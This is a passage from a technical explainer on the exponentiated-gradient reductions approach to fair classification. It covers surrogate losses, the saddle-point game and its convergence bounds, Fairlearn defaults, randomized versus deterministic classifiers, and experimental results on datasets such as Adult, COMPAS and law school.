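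Some extensions may need a specially adapted learner. In *Fair Regression*, Agarwal and colleagues turn a numerical prediction into many yes-or-no questions about whether it reaches a given threshold, and they give the classifier the threshold as an extra feature. They concede that off-the-shelf cost-sensitive learners may not exist for this format, though gradient-based learners can usually be adapted.

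The theory achieves this generality by assuming that the learner finds the true minimum of the weighted error. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017), which extended the approach to very large numbers of subgroups, explains that a perfect cost-sensitive learner is equivalent to a perfect agnostic learner, meaning one that finds the best classifier in a family even when none of them fits the data perfectly. This is a strong assumption, because agnostic learning is computationally hard in the worst case, even for linear threshold rules. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression as a stand-in for the perfect learner in their experiments, and they argue that such heuristics often do well on real data even where the worst case is intractable.

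A learner that is only nearly perfect would do little harm. *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (Alabi, 2019) defines an approximate optimizer as one whose result exceeds the true minimum by at most a set tolerance times the size of the weight vector. In the 2018 convergence proof, a learner that always came within τ of the smallest Lagrangian would add only τ to the final error bound. But usually nobody can verify τ, because a training program reports the loss it reached, which is generally not the weighted error.

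### Surrogate losses

The number of mistakes is hard to minimize directly because it stays constant under most small changes to a model and then jumps, so an optimizer has no useful slope to follow. Learning algorithms instead compute a score t for each person, predict 1 when t is positive, and minimize a smooth surrogate loss. For logistic regression, this loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵗ) for a positive label and log(1 + eᵗ) for a negative one, multiplied by the example's weight.

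Minimizing the surrogate can lead to the wrong classifier. Suppose the family contains only scores of the form t = θx, and the data are three positive examples with x = 1 and one negative example with x = 10. Any positive θ makes one mistake, while any negative θ makes three. But the slope of the logistic loss at θ = 0 is −3/2 + 10/2 = 3.5, so the minimum lies at a negative θ. The learner therefore returns a classifier with three mistakes, because the negative example contributes more to the slope than the three positive examples combined.

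This cannot happen if the family contains every possible score function and the data are unlimited. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs* (Scott, 2010) shows that a low surrogate loss then guarantees a low cost exactly when the surrogate meets a calibration condition. Many common losses meet it, including the weighted logistic loss. For the people in group a with a 0.4 chance of a positive label, the score that minimizes this loss corresponds to a probability of 0.52/(0.52 + 0.42) ≈ 0.55, which is above one half, so the prediction is 1, as it should be.

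Song and colleagues ask the same question about a related way of training fair classifiers, which uses two surrogates. One, L, stands in for classification error. The other, $\bar L$, stands in for the error of guessing a person's group from the decision, and the learner minimizes the first minus λ times the second. A classifier whose decisions reveal little about the group therefore gets a lower total. The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which the minimizer makes the same decisions as the best classifier for the original objective, which counts actual mistakes and decisions. For demographic parity and convex losses (with some technical assumptions) the conditions concern only the slopes of the losses at a score of zero:

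$$L_1'<L_{-1}',\qquad L_1'-L_{-1}'=\bar L_1'-\bar L_{-1}',$$
$$\alpha L_1'+(1-\alpha)L_{-1}'=\lambda\big[\bar\alpha\bar L_1'+(1-\bar\alpha)\bar L_{-1}'\big].$$

The subscripts 1 and −1 refer to the two labels in L and the two groups in $\bar L$. α and $\bar\alpha$ set the relative costs of the two kinds of error in each part. The first and last conditions correspond to known conditions for ordinary cost-sensitive learning. The middle condition is new and requires the two surrogates to have the same gap between their slopes. If the fairness surrogate's gap were twice as large and the other conditions held, the classifier would behave as though λ were twice its stated value. Equal opportunity has three similar conditions.

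Logistic regression with a fairness term that is linear in the score, a version of the method of Zafar and colleagues, meets all three conditions. For this combination, Song and colleagues also prove that the original objective exceeds its best achievable value by at most the square root of half the excess surrogate loss. If the surrogate loss is within 0.02 of its best value, the original objective is therefore within 0.1 of its own.

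The guarantee holds only while λ is below a limit that depends on the data. Take people who have a 0.1 chance of a positive label and a 0.7 chance of belonging to a group that makes up half the population. Lowering their score by one more unit always earns a fairness reward of 0.2λ, but the logistic loss never charges more than 0.1 for it. If λ exceeds 0.5, the score can fall forever and no minimum exists. In a simulation where the limit was 1.18, the excess risk stayed small below it and rose steeply beyond it. On the borrower data, with people under 25 as one group, the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.127 to 0.0015 at λ = 0.9 and then grew to 0.489 at λ = 2. (The 0.0015 is flattering. The data contain only about 217 delinquent borrowers under 25, so a single person moves their rate by 0.005, and the paper picked λ = 0.9 by looking at the same held-out results.)

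The 2018 reduction avoids this limit. It adds each person's error cost and fairness cost, then applies one surrogate loss to the sum. The weights and the logistic loss are never negative, so the total cannot fall below zero, whatever the Lagrange multipliers are. The slopes also match automatically, because there is only one loss. But the theorem of Song and colleagues, like Scott's, assumes unlimited data and unrestricted score functions. Neither result covers the four-point example or logistic regression on a few dozen features, where the learner may return a classifier far from the one with the lowest cost.

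### Models that fit the training data perfectly

Very flexible models come closer to the unrestricted case, but example weights can lose their effect on them. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the weights influence a deep network early in training, but that this influence fades if the network can separate the training data. A network that gets every example right has a weighted error of zero under any positive weights, so the same predictions still minimize the error when the weights change. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the effect. Wang and Chatterji (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the failure to losses with exponential tails, such as the logistic loss, and showed that losses with polynomial tails restore the effect of the weights.

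The constraints also stop working as intended when a network memorizes its training data. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) points out that if a network has perfect training accuracy in every group, there is no meaningful bias to measure on the training data. All the true positive rates are 1 and all the false positive rates are 0, so equalized odds is satisfied and the reduction adds no cost, however unequal the error rates are on new people. Demographic parity is still violated if the base rates differ. But an added cost smaller than 1 does not change the labels that the network has memorized, and one larger than 1 flips every negative label or every positive label in the group at once.

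## The algorithm and its guarantees

A cost-sensitive learner can find the best classifier for any given multipliers, but it does not choose the multipliers. If they are too low, that classifier is still unfair despite the penalty, and if they are too high, it is unfair in the other direction. Agarwal and colleagues find the right multipliers by treating the problem as a game.

### Learner against opponent

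The learner picks a mixture Q and tries to make the Lagrangian small. An imaginary opponent picks the multipliers and tries to make it large:

$$\min_{Q}\ \max_{\lambda\ge0,\ \sum_k\lambda_k\le B}\ L(Q,\lambda),\qquad L(Q,\lambda)=\mathrm{err}(Q)+\sum_k\lambda_k\big(\gamma_k(Q)-\hat c_k\big).$$

Here $\gamma_k(Q)$ is the k-th entry of $M\mu(Q)$, and $\hat c_k$ is the original slack $c_k$ plus an allowance $\varepsilon_k$ for sampling error. Everything in L comes from the training data.

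The opponent gains by raising a constraint's multiplier when the learner violates that constraint. If the learner satisfies every constraint with room to spare, the opponent does best by setting all the multipliers to zero, and the Lagrangian equals the error. Without the cap B, the multipliers could grow forever and the learner would have to satisfy every constraint. The cap makes the algorithm workable but allows a small violation.

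A saddle point is a pair of choices at which neither player gains by changing only their own. One always exists here, because L is linear in Q and in λ and both players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets. At the saddle point for the earlier example of the lender with four rules, the learner uses h₁ a third of the time and h₄ two thirds of the time. The opponent adds δ = 1/3 to the cost of each approval in group 1 and subtracts half as much in group 2. At this δ, h₁ and h₄ tie, so the learner gains nothing by favouring either. The opponent cannot gain by changing δ, because the selection rates are equal.

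In practice the algorithm stops at a ν-approximate saddle point, where neither player could gain more than ν, a small amount the user chooses.

### One round

The algorithm keeps a running score $\theta_k$ for each constraint, starting at zero, and repeats five steps.

1. It converts the scores into multipliers: $\lambda_k=B\,e^{\theta_k}\big/\big(1+\sum_{k'}e^{\theta_{k'}}\big)$.
2. It turns the multipliers into costs on the training examples and calls the learner, which returns the classifier $h_t$ with the smallest Lagrangian.
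3. It averages. The mixture $\hat Q_t$ gives each of the t classifiers so far a weight of 1/t, and $\hat\lambda_t$ is the average of the multipliers so far.
4. It computes how much each player could gain by abandoning these averages. If the larger gain, $\nu_t$, is at most ν, it returns $\hat Q_t$ and stops.
5. Otherwise it updates each score, $\theta_k\leftarrow\theta_k+\eta\,(\gamma_k(h_t)-\hat c_k)$, where η is the learning rate.

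The name "exponentiated gradient" comes from the first and last steps. Each constraint's weight is the exponential of its score, so adding to the score multiplies the weight. With η = 1, a violation of 0.133 raises the weight by 14%. The 1 in the denominator is the weight of an extra option that imposes no penalty. If every constraint is satisfied with room to spare, all the scores fall and the budget gradually shifts to that option.

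The gap test in step 4 needs each player's best response. The opponent's takes little computation, since it is either zero or the whole budget B on the most violated constraint. The learner's requires one more training run with the average multipliers.

With B = 1, η = 1 and no slack, the lender's game begins as follows. Each total adds the fairness charges to the number of wrong decisions out of 600.

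| Round | Charge δ | Total for h₁ | Total for h₄ | Learner picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 120.0 | 140.0 | h₁ |
| 2 | 0.133 | 125.3 | 137.3 | h₁ |
| 3 | 0.265 | 130.6 | 134.7 | h₁ |
| 4 | 0.393 | 135.7 | 132.1 | h₄ |
| 5 | 0.329 | 133.2 | 133.4 | h₁ |
| 6 | 0.456 | 138.2 | 130.9 | h₄ |
| 7 | 0.393 | 135.7 | 132.1 | h₄ |

Under demographic parity or equalized odds, the first classifier is always the ordinary unconstrained one, because all multipliers start equal and the upper and lower constraints for each group cancel out. The penalty for violating the constraints then grows until h₄ has a lower sum of error and penalty. From round 5 on, the learner repeats the sequence h₁, h₄, h₄.

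None of these individual choices is fair. But after 100 rounds the learner has picked h₁ 35 times and h₄ 65 times, and mixing the two in those proportions selects 27% of group 1 and 26.5% of group 2. This mixture makes 133.0 wrong decisions on average, compared with 133.3 for the best exactly fair mixture.

A cap B that is too tight can leave the gap in selection rates unchanged. The largest penalty the opponent can impose is δ = 2B. With B = 0.1, that is 0.2, which is below 1/3, so the learner would pick h₁ in every round and the selection rates would stay at 40% and 20%.

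### Why the averages converge

Agarwal and colleagues take the scheme from work by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire in 1996 on repeated games. It relies on a property of the opponent's update called no regret. Regret is the extra amount the opponent would have collected over T rounds with the best fixed multipliers, chosen with hindsight. Exponentiated gradient keeps the regret below

$$\zeta_T=\frac{B\log(|\mathcal K|+1)}{\eta}+\eta\rho^2BT,$$

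whichever classifiers the learner picks. Here $|\mathcal K|$ is the number of constraints, and ρ is the largest amount, in either direction, by which any single classifier can differ from a constraint's limit. With a suitable η, the regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

The rest of the proof is one chain. For any fixed multipliers λ within the budget,

$$L(\hat Q,\lambda)=\frac1T\sum_t L(h_t,\lambda)\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_t L(h_t,\lambda_t)+\frac{\zeta_T}{T}\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_t L(\hat Q,\lambda_t)+\frac{\zeta_T}{T}=L(\hat Q,\hat\lambda)+\frac{\zeta_T}{T}.$$

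The first inequality is the regret bound. The second holds because $h_t$ was the learner's best reply to $\lambda_t$, so the mixture cannot do better against the same multipliers. Together they show that the opponent could not gain more than $\zeta_T/T$ by switching from its average multipliers to any others. A similar chain of inequalities gives the same limit for the learner.

The last equality uses linearity in λ, which holds for any Lagrangian. The first uses linearity in Q, meaning that the error and moments of a mixture are the averages of its members' errors and moments. This step relies on the condition that events may not depend on the classifier, which a constraint on precision would violate.

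### How many rounds it takes

Dividing the regret bound by the number of rounds t gives the paper's first theorem:

$$\nu_t\ \le\ \frac{B\log(|\mathcal K|+1)}{\eta t}+\eta\rho^2B.$$

The first term accounts for starting without knowing which constraints matter, and it shrinks with more rounds. It grows very slowly with the number of constraints, so going from 4 to 400 makes it less than four times as large. The second term accounts for overshooting, as the lender's charge did in round 6. A smaller learning rate reduces this term but makes the start slower, while more rounds don't reduce it.

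Setting η = ν/(2ρ²B) limits the second term to ν/2, and the first falls to the same level after

$$\frac{4\rho^2B^2\log(|\mathcal K|+1)}{\nu^2}$$

rounds at most. Halving ν or doubling B therefore quadruples the limit.

This is a worst-case figure, and the lender's game converges much faster. Its ρ is 0.133, so the theorem guarantees a gap of at most 0.034 after 100 rounds. The actual gap is 0.0027, which the theorem would guarantee only after nearly 16,000 rounds.

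Boubekraoui and colleagues prove the same convergence rate for their extension of the method. In their bound, running more rounds does not reduce the learner's own shortfall τ.

### What "near-optimal" means

A small gap is a statement about a game on the training data. The second theorem converts it into a statement about the population. Let Q* be the most accurate mixture of classifiers from $\mathcal H$ that meets the original constraints in the population. Then with high probability any ν-approximate saddle point gives a mixture $\hat Q$ with

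$$\mathrm{err}(\hat Q)\le\mathrm{err}(Q^*)+2\nu+\tilde O(n^{-\alpha}),$$
$$\gamma_k(\hat Q)\le c_k+\frac{1+2\nu}{B}+\sum_j|M_{kj}|\,\tilde O(n_j^{-\alpha})\quad\text{for every }k.$$

Here n is the number of training examples and $n_j$ is the number that fall in the event $\mathcal E_j$. The symbol Õ omits constants and the dependence on the confidence level. The exponent α depends on how easily the family $\mathcal H$ can fit random labels, and is 1/2 for most common families.

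"Near-optimal" means close to the best fair mixture of classifiers from the same family. If the family contains only poor classifiers, the result will be poor too. The guarantee also applies to expected rates, averaged over the random draws, and the actual rates in any one batch of applicants will vary around them.

The bounds contain three kinds of error. The first comes from stopping early and adds at most 2ν to the error rate, one ν for each player's possible gain.

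The second comes from the cap on the multipliers. Suppose the mixture exceeds its worst constraint by v on the training data. The opponent could put the full multiplier weight B on that constraint, which adds a penalty of Bv. At an approximate saddle point, the mixture's error plus Bv can exceed the error of any fair mixture by at most 2ν. Two error rates differ by at most 1, so v is at most (1 + 2ν)/B. With B = 100 and ν = 0.01, this bound is 0.0102, or about one percentage point beyond the slack and the sampling error.

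The 1 in that formula is usually much larger than necessary, because fairness rarely lowers accuracy by anything close to 100 percentage points. For the lender, it adds 13.3 mistakes in 600, or 0.022. Replacing the 1 with 0.022 reduces the limit from 0.0102 to about 0.0004.

The third kind is sampling error, which no amount of computing removes. For fairness it depends on the size of each group. The appendix of the paper gives explicit constants, and under them the allowance for a constraint has to be at least

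$$\varepsilon_k=\sum_j|M_{kj}|\,w_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{2+\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln(2/\beta)}}{\sqrt{n_j}}+2R_{n_j}(\mathcal H),$$

where $R_{n_j}(\mathcal H)$ measures the richness of the family and β is the probability of failure for each average. The final violation can include this allowance twice, once because the algorithm loosens the training constraint by that much and once because the training rates may differ from the true ones.

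With 10,000 training examples, 100 of them from a minority group, and β = 0.01, the allowance for the minority's selection rate would be 0.36 for the group plus 0.04 for the overall rate, even if the richness term were zero. The guarantee doubles this total, so it would permit a gap of about 80 percentage points. With a hundred times as much data, the permitted gap would fall to 8 points. By comparison, an estimate of one fixed classifier's selection rate from 100 people would usually be within 10 points of the true rate. The bound is much looser because the learner chooses a classifier after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for every classifier in the family at once.

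Equalized odds makes this harder because it splits each group by true label. The lender has 400 applicants in group 2, but only 100 of them would repay, so the group's true positive rate is estimated from those 100.

In the third theorem, Agarwal and colleagues balance the three kinds of error by setting ν in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$ and B in proportion to $n^{\alpha}$. Both optimization errors then shrink as fast as the sampling error, since optimizing far more precisely than the data can support has little benefit. The algorithm stops within a number of rounds proportional to $\rho^2n^{4\alpha}\ln|\mathcal K|$, a bound that grows with the square of the sample size when α = 1/2.

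For 10,000 examples, and with both constants of proportionality equal to 1, this gives ν = 0.01 and B = 100. Demographic parity with two groups has four constraints, and the paper takes ρ to be at most 2. The limit is then

$$\frac{4\times2^2\times100^2\times\ln5}{0.01^2}\approx2.6\text{ billion rounds,}$$

each with at least one training run. Using the lender's ρ of 0.133 brings it down to about 11 million, which is still far too many.

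### What the software does

Fairlearn and IBM's toolkit AIF360 both stop after 50 rounds by default. For 50 rounds with B = 100 and ρ = 2, the first theorem bounds the gap by about 72 even at the best learning rate. Error rates never exceed 1, so that bound is useless.

The result can still be good, because the second theorem applies to any approximate saddle point, however the algorithm found it. The guarantee depends on the measured gap, which Fairlearn's *exponentiated_gradient.py* tries to shrink quickly in two ways. After every round from the second on, it solves a small linear program to find the best mixture of the classifiers found so far, then keeps either that mixture or the plain average, whichever has the smaller gap. For the lender, the linear program would give the exact answer in round 4, when h₄ appears. The code also starts with a much larger learning rate than the theorem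 recommends and lowers it when progress stalls. If it reaches the limit, it returns the mixture with the smallest gap so far and records that gap for the user to check.

In AIF360's demonstration notebook, *demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn*, the algorithm finished after 29 calls to the base learner. It probably ran fewer than 29 rounds, because the gap test also calls the base learner. The algorithm may take longer on other problems. The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* lists among the method's drawbacks slow convergence, sensitivity to the learning rate and tolerance, and the computation required for repeated retraining.

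Fairlearn sets the cap B to 1/`eps`, which is 100 at the default `eps` of 0.01. According to the release notes for v0.5.0, `eps` now controls only this cap, and users set the permitted slack separately as part of the constraint. That slack also defaults to 0.01. If the gap is small, the default settings therefore allow a group's selection rate in the training data to differ from the overall rate by a little over 0.02.

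A small recorded gap proves little if the learner is unreliable. To measure how much the learner could gain, the algorithm needs the best classifier for the average multipliers, and it can only search for that classifier by calling the same learner again. If the learner misses it, the recorded gap is smaller than the true gap.

### Picking one classifier from a grid

An organisation may want a single classifier, even if it is slightly less accurate or less fair. Agarwal and colleagues offer a second algorithm for this. It relies on the fact that, at the saddle point, every classifier in the optimal mixture is a best reply to the optimal multipliers. If those multipliers were known, one call to the learner would return a member of the mixture.

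Grid search trains a classifier for each of a range of multipliers and lets the user choose the preferred combination of accuracy and fairness. By default, Fairlearn trains 10 classifiers and picks the one with the smallest equally weighted sum of error and constraint violation.

Grid search is practical only with very few constraints. Under demographic parity, the penalties for two groups depend on a single number, and each further group adds another. Equalized odds needs twice as many numbers. With four groups, the grid has three dimensions under demographic parity and six under equalized odds, so trying ten values per dimension would take a thousand training runs for demographic parity and a million for equalized odds. The game scales much better because its bound on the number of training runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints.

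Grid search can also miss a good fair classifier. The lender's learner doesn't return h₂ at any charge, so the grid contains only h₁ and h₄. Fairlearn's rule would choose h₄ (error 0.233, largest violation 0.067) over h₁ (error 0.200, largest violation 0.133). But h₂ has the same error as h₄ and no violation. The problem is less severe with a rich family of classifiers and plenty of data, because the selection rates then tend to change gradually with the charge, and a finer grid can get closer to equality.

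### Should a decision depend on a draw?

Randomizing can improve accuracy a lot under fairness constraints, although it never does without them. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022; a different Agarwal) demonstrate the improvement with a small example in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*. All members of one group look identical, and three quarters of them have positive labels. The other group, of the same size, splits into two equal halves, one with as many positive labels as negative ones and the other with only negative labels. A deterministic classifier has to accept all or none of the first group, so under demographic parity it must do the same with the second, and its overall error is 1/2 either way. A randomized classifier can accept each member of the first group with probability 1/2 and accept only the mixed half of the second, which reduces the error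 to 3/8.

Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019) point out in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* that randomized classifiers are hard to test and debug, and that they invite repeated attempts. If a filter randomly stops 99% of messages, a spammer can send hundreds of copies and expect some to get through. Similarly, a loan applicant whom only h₁ would approve can raise the chance of a loan to 70% by applying three times. Retrying would also undo the fairness. Suppose that in each group the looser rule approves everyone the stricter rule does. If everyone whom either rule would approve kept applying until they got a loan, the lender would approve 40% of group 1 and 30% of group 2.

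In *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018) also object on fairness grounds to methods that equalize error rates by randomizing some people's decisions after training. Such methods waste information that the decision-maker already has. They choose who gets a random answer by chance, so even someone whose case is clear can get one. And nobody benefits if the method only makes predictions worse for the better-served group.

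These objections apply less to the reduction. Every classifier in its mixture uses the applicant's features, so chance affects only the people on whom the classifiers disagree. The lender's mixture also helps some people, since it raises average approvals in group 2 from 80 to about 107, while approvals in group 1 fall from 80 to 53. Under equalized odds the third objection may still hold, because the most accurate fair mixture might reach equality by serving one group worse. Noriega-Campero and colleagues propose collecting extra information about the people who are hardest to classify instead. On Mexican household data and American income data, this gave both groups lower error rates than randomizing did for the same amount of information, but it works only if the decision-maker can go back and ask for more.

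One could also convert the finished mixture into a deterministic rule, usually by thresholding, which approves anyone whose chance of approval exceeds one half. For the lender this gives h₄, because h₄ has two thirds of the weight, and the selection rates are unequal again. Cotter and colleagues analyze an alternative called hashing, which replaces the random draw with a random-looking but repeatable number computed from the applicant's features. The group rates then stay close to the mixture's, provided that no single set of features accounts for a large share of the people. In one of their tests, on law school data, thresholding changed the fairness measure by up to 0.11 on new examples and hashing by up to 0.03. On the COMPAS data, thresholding did slightly better.

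Hashing makes the decision repeatable, but it is still arbitrary, and two applicants whose incomes differ by a dollar may get opposite decisions. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) shows that hashing is almost as bad as possible at treating similar people alike. Drawing one threshold and using it for everybody is much better at this, but each group's approval rate varies more from draw to draw. For the lender, one third of draws would approve 40% of group 1 and 30% of group 2, another third would approve 20% and 30%, and the rest would approve 20% of each. The groups' approval rates are equal on average over the draws, but the lender draws only once, so the rates it gets may be unequal.

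Deterministic classifiers can be arbitrary too. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) found that training for group fairness can increase the disagreement among models that are equally good overall, so that a person's outcome depends more on which model the organisation happens to adopt. A mixture at least makes this kind of luck visible by assigning it a probability, which a deterministic model does not do.

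Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, go further and argue that fairness often requires chance. They build on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that a person has a claim to a good when fairness requires that they receive it. If two patients have nearly equal claims to one kidney, always giving it to the patient with the slightly stronger claim completely overrides the other's claim. A lottery weighted by the strength of the claims gives both patients a real chance. Jain and colleagues add that many organisations buy the same software, so a mistake by a deterministic system can exclude the same person from all of them. They report that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 use the same hiring vendor. If each organisation ran its own independent draw, the rejections would be spread across more people.

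This argument defends lotteries well but only partly defends the reduction's mixtures. Broome's lottery gives people with stronger claims better chances, and gives everyone with a claim some chance. The lender's mixture instead uses weights chosen to equalize two selection rates. An applicant approved only by h₄ is twice as likely to get a loan as one approved only by h₁, whichever is more likely to repay, and an applicant rejected by both rules has no chance.

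## How well the method works in experiments

The theoretical bounds are too loose to predict results on a few thousand records, so the evidence that the method works in practice comes from experiments. Agarwal and colleagues ran the first ones in 2018. A March 2026 study ran the same algorithm on smaller versions of two of their data sets and on others, and also tested an extension to more than two possible predictions.

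### The 2018 tests

Agarwal and colleagues used four data sets:

| Data set | Examples | What the classifier predicts | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 a year | Gender |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Race (Black or white) |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Race (Black or white) |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Having a prestigious occupation | Gender |

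"A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" also tests the method on Adult with four groups, formed by combining gender with a division into white and non-white. Each experiment used logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees as the base learners, trained on a random 75% of the examples and tested on the rest. Varying the slack from 0.001 to 0.1 gave, for each combination, a curve of test error against the largest gap between any group's rate and the overall rate.

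"A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" compares the reduction with ordinary classifiers and with Hardt and colleagues' post-processing. For demographic parity, it also includes two methods from Kamiran and Calders, reweighting and relabeling. Relabeling trains an ordinary classifier, changes the labels of training examples close to its decision boundary until the disparity is gone, and then trains again. For equalized odds, post-processing was the only other fairness method in the comparison.

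On every data set, the error rates varied much less than the fairness gaps. Almost all the methods could remove most of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, although the relative increase in error was larger on the Dutch census data. Reweighting gave accurate classifiers that often kept substantial disparities, while relabeling often gave classifiers that were less accurate and less fair than another method's. Post-processing reduced the disparity to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it sometimes made more mistakes than an equally fair mixture from the reduction, and in the other cases the reduction matched it.

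Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the reduction did at least as well as every other method "up to statistical uncertainty". That uncertainty is fairly large on the smaller data sets. The COMPAS test set has about 1,980 people, so an error rate near one third has a 95% margin of about two percentage points either way. The paper also presents its results only as plots, which makes small differences hard to read.

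The tests also do not show how much accuracy the reduction loses when its classifiers cannot use the protected attribute. Agarwal and colleagues gave all the methods this attribute as a feature to make the comparison with post-processing, which always needs it, fair.

Grid search, the version that returns a single classifier, sometimes did not reach the lowest disparities on the training data but did about as well on the test data. With four groups, it took too much computation to run.

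### The same algorithm in 2026

Boubekraoui and colleagues report exact figures. They built on Fairlearn's code and used logistic regression as the base learner. They tested by ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. For yes-or-no predictions, their demographic parity and equalized odds versions are the same as the 2018 algorithm, but their combined version, which imposes both criteria, is new.

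| Data set | Version | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (30,940) | Unconstrained | 0.185 | 0.140 | 0.836 |
| | Demographic parity | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.817 |
| | Equalized odds | 0.095 | 0.042 | 0.822 |
| | Combined | 0.077 | 0.119 | 0.829 |
| COMPAS (6,167) | Unconstrained | 0.174 | 0.102 | 0.675 |
| | Demographic parity | 0.041 | 0.061 | 0.665 |
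| | Equalized odds | 0.047 | 0.032 | 0.667 |
| | Combined | 0.063 | 0.038 | 0.670 |
| German credit (1,000) | Unconstrained | 0.212 | 0.181 | 0.752 |
| | Demographic parity | 0.109 | 0.106 | 0.742 |
| | Equalized odds | 0.155 | 0.139 | 0.748 |
| | Combined | 0.155 | 0.116 | 0.746 |

The pattern of 2018 holds up. Each version shrinks the gap it targets, and none costs more than two percentage points of accuracy.

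Some of the remaining gap is due to chance. Each COMPAS test fold has about 617 people. If they formed two equal groups with identical true selection rates of about one half, the observed rates would still differ by about 0.03 on average. The gap that remains under demographic parity, 0.041, is not much larger. The German folds have only 100 people each, and their gaps vary so much between folds that the ranking of the three versions means little.

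On the Adult dataset, enforcing demographic parity almost closed the gap in selection rates but nearly doubled the gap in true positive rates. Boubekraoui and colleagues report only the sizes of the gaps, not their directions, but the gap in true positive rates almost certainly reversed. A smaller share of women than men in the data have high incomes, so if the classifier selects both at the same rate, a high-earning woman is more likely to be selected than a high-earning man.

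The combined version avoids this side effect, but on Adult and COMPAS it meets each criterion less well than the version dedicated to that criterion. The two criteria conflict when base rates differ, so some compromise was inevitable. The combined version is also slightly more accurate on both data sets, probably because it enforces less.

Neither study measured precision by group, but the 2026 figures allow a rough calculation. On Adult, the averages for the equalized odds version imply a true positive rate of about 48% and a false positive rate of about 7%. If both rates were the same for men and women, and 30% of men and 11% of women had high incomes, precision would be about 75% for men and 46% for women. A classifier that looks good in the table could therefore be far from predictive parity.

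### More than two possible predictions

The extension, Generalised Exponentiated Gradient, requires equal rates for every possible prediction, so nobody has to decide which outcome is favourable. The number of constraints grows quickly as a result. With two groups and five possible predictions, demographic parity takes 20 inequalities, equalized odds 100, and the combination 120.

The extension also has to turn these constraints into training examples. For each person, the algorithm scores every possible label on both accuracy and fairness, but it gives the learner only the highest-scoring label and a single weight, the largest absolute score. Suppose three labels score 0.5, 0.4 and −1.3. The first two are almost equally good and the third is much worse, but the learner receives the first label with a weight of 1.3 and treats the other two as equally bad. The convergence proof assumes a learner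 that comes close to minimizing the full objective, and a learner trained on these simplified examples may not.

Boubekraoui and colleagues tested the extension on seven data sets with three or more labels. These are the results for the equalized odds version with logistic regression:

| Data set (protected attribute) | Share of the commonest label | Accuracy before → after | Gap in selection rates before → after | Gap in true positive rates before → after |
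|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive choice (religion) | 0.427 | 0.606 → 0.605 | 0.117 → 0.048 | 0.217 → 0.154 |
| Community crime (race) | 0.238 | 0.474 → 0.447 | 0.382 → 0.296 | 0.519 → 0.393 |
| Drug use (race) | 0.529 | 0.687 → 0.692 | 0.213 → 0.194 | 0.359 → 0.324 |
| Law school admission (gender) | 0.416 | 0.666 → 0.688 | 0.083 → 0.047 | 0.105 → 0.078 |
| Obesity (age) | 0.235 | 0.668 → 0.648 | 0.050 → 0.063 | 0.573 → 0.368 |
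| Parkinson's disease (age) | 0.446 | 0.473 → 0.479 | 0.214 → 0.131 | 0.352 → 0.156 |
| Wine quality (type of wine) | 0.453 | 0.454 → 0.464 | 0.115 → 0.024 | 0.155 → 0.058 |

Across seven data sets and three measures of fairness, at least one version of the extension beat plain logistic regression on both fairness and predictive quality in 19 of 21 comparisons. The gap in true positive rates fell on all seven data sets, and accuracy rose on four.

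Some of these improvements were easy to achieve. On the wine data, plain logistic regression is right 45.4% of the time, and a rule that always guesses the most common label would be right 45.3% of the time. That rule also satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds perfectly, because it gives everyone the same prediction. Making the classifier fairer without losing accuracy therefore proves little, since it was barely more accurate than the rule to begin with. The Parkinson's data have nearly the same problem. The law school result is more persuasive, since the classifier there is far better than guessing and still improved.

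### Where the extension does badly

With logistic regression, the largest loss of accuracy was on the crime data, which have five labels. The demographic parity version cut the gap in selection rates from 0.382 to 0.193, but accuracy fell from 47.4% to 34.3%. Boubekraoui and colleagues suggest that the number of labels caused the loss, and accuracy also fell somewhat on the obesity data, which have five labels too, under two of the three versions. The shortcut with the scores may contribute, because it discards more information when there are more labels. Results on these two data sets were also the most sensitive to the algorithm's settings.

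The results are less consistent with stronger base learners. The worst case is the Parkinson's data with XGBoost, an implementation of boosted trees. When Boubekraoui and colleagues imposed equalized odds, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 66.8%. The gap in true positive rates, which the constraint was supposed to close, grew from 0.173 to 0.250, and the gap in selection rates doubled.

Two of the other XGBoost results look implausibly good. Plain XGBoost predicted contraceptive choice with 99.6% accuracy and law school admission scores with 100.0%, compared with 60.6% and 66.6% for logistic regression. Accuracy this high suggests that one of the features reveals the label. If so, the results are weak evidence about realistic problems, but they still show how differently enforcing the two criteria affects a nearly perfect classifier. The equalized odds version of the extension changed nothing on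 either data set. On the law school data, the demographic parity version cut the gap in selection rates from 0.134 to 0.034, but it lowered accuracy to 97.8% and raised the gap in true positive rates from almost zero to 0.203.

The Alan Turing Institute warns that the method may significantly reduce accuracy and that practitioners cannot always see the trade-off clearly. The crime and Parkinson's results support this warning.

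### Rivals, running time and benchmarks

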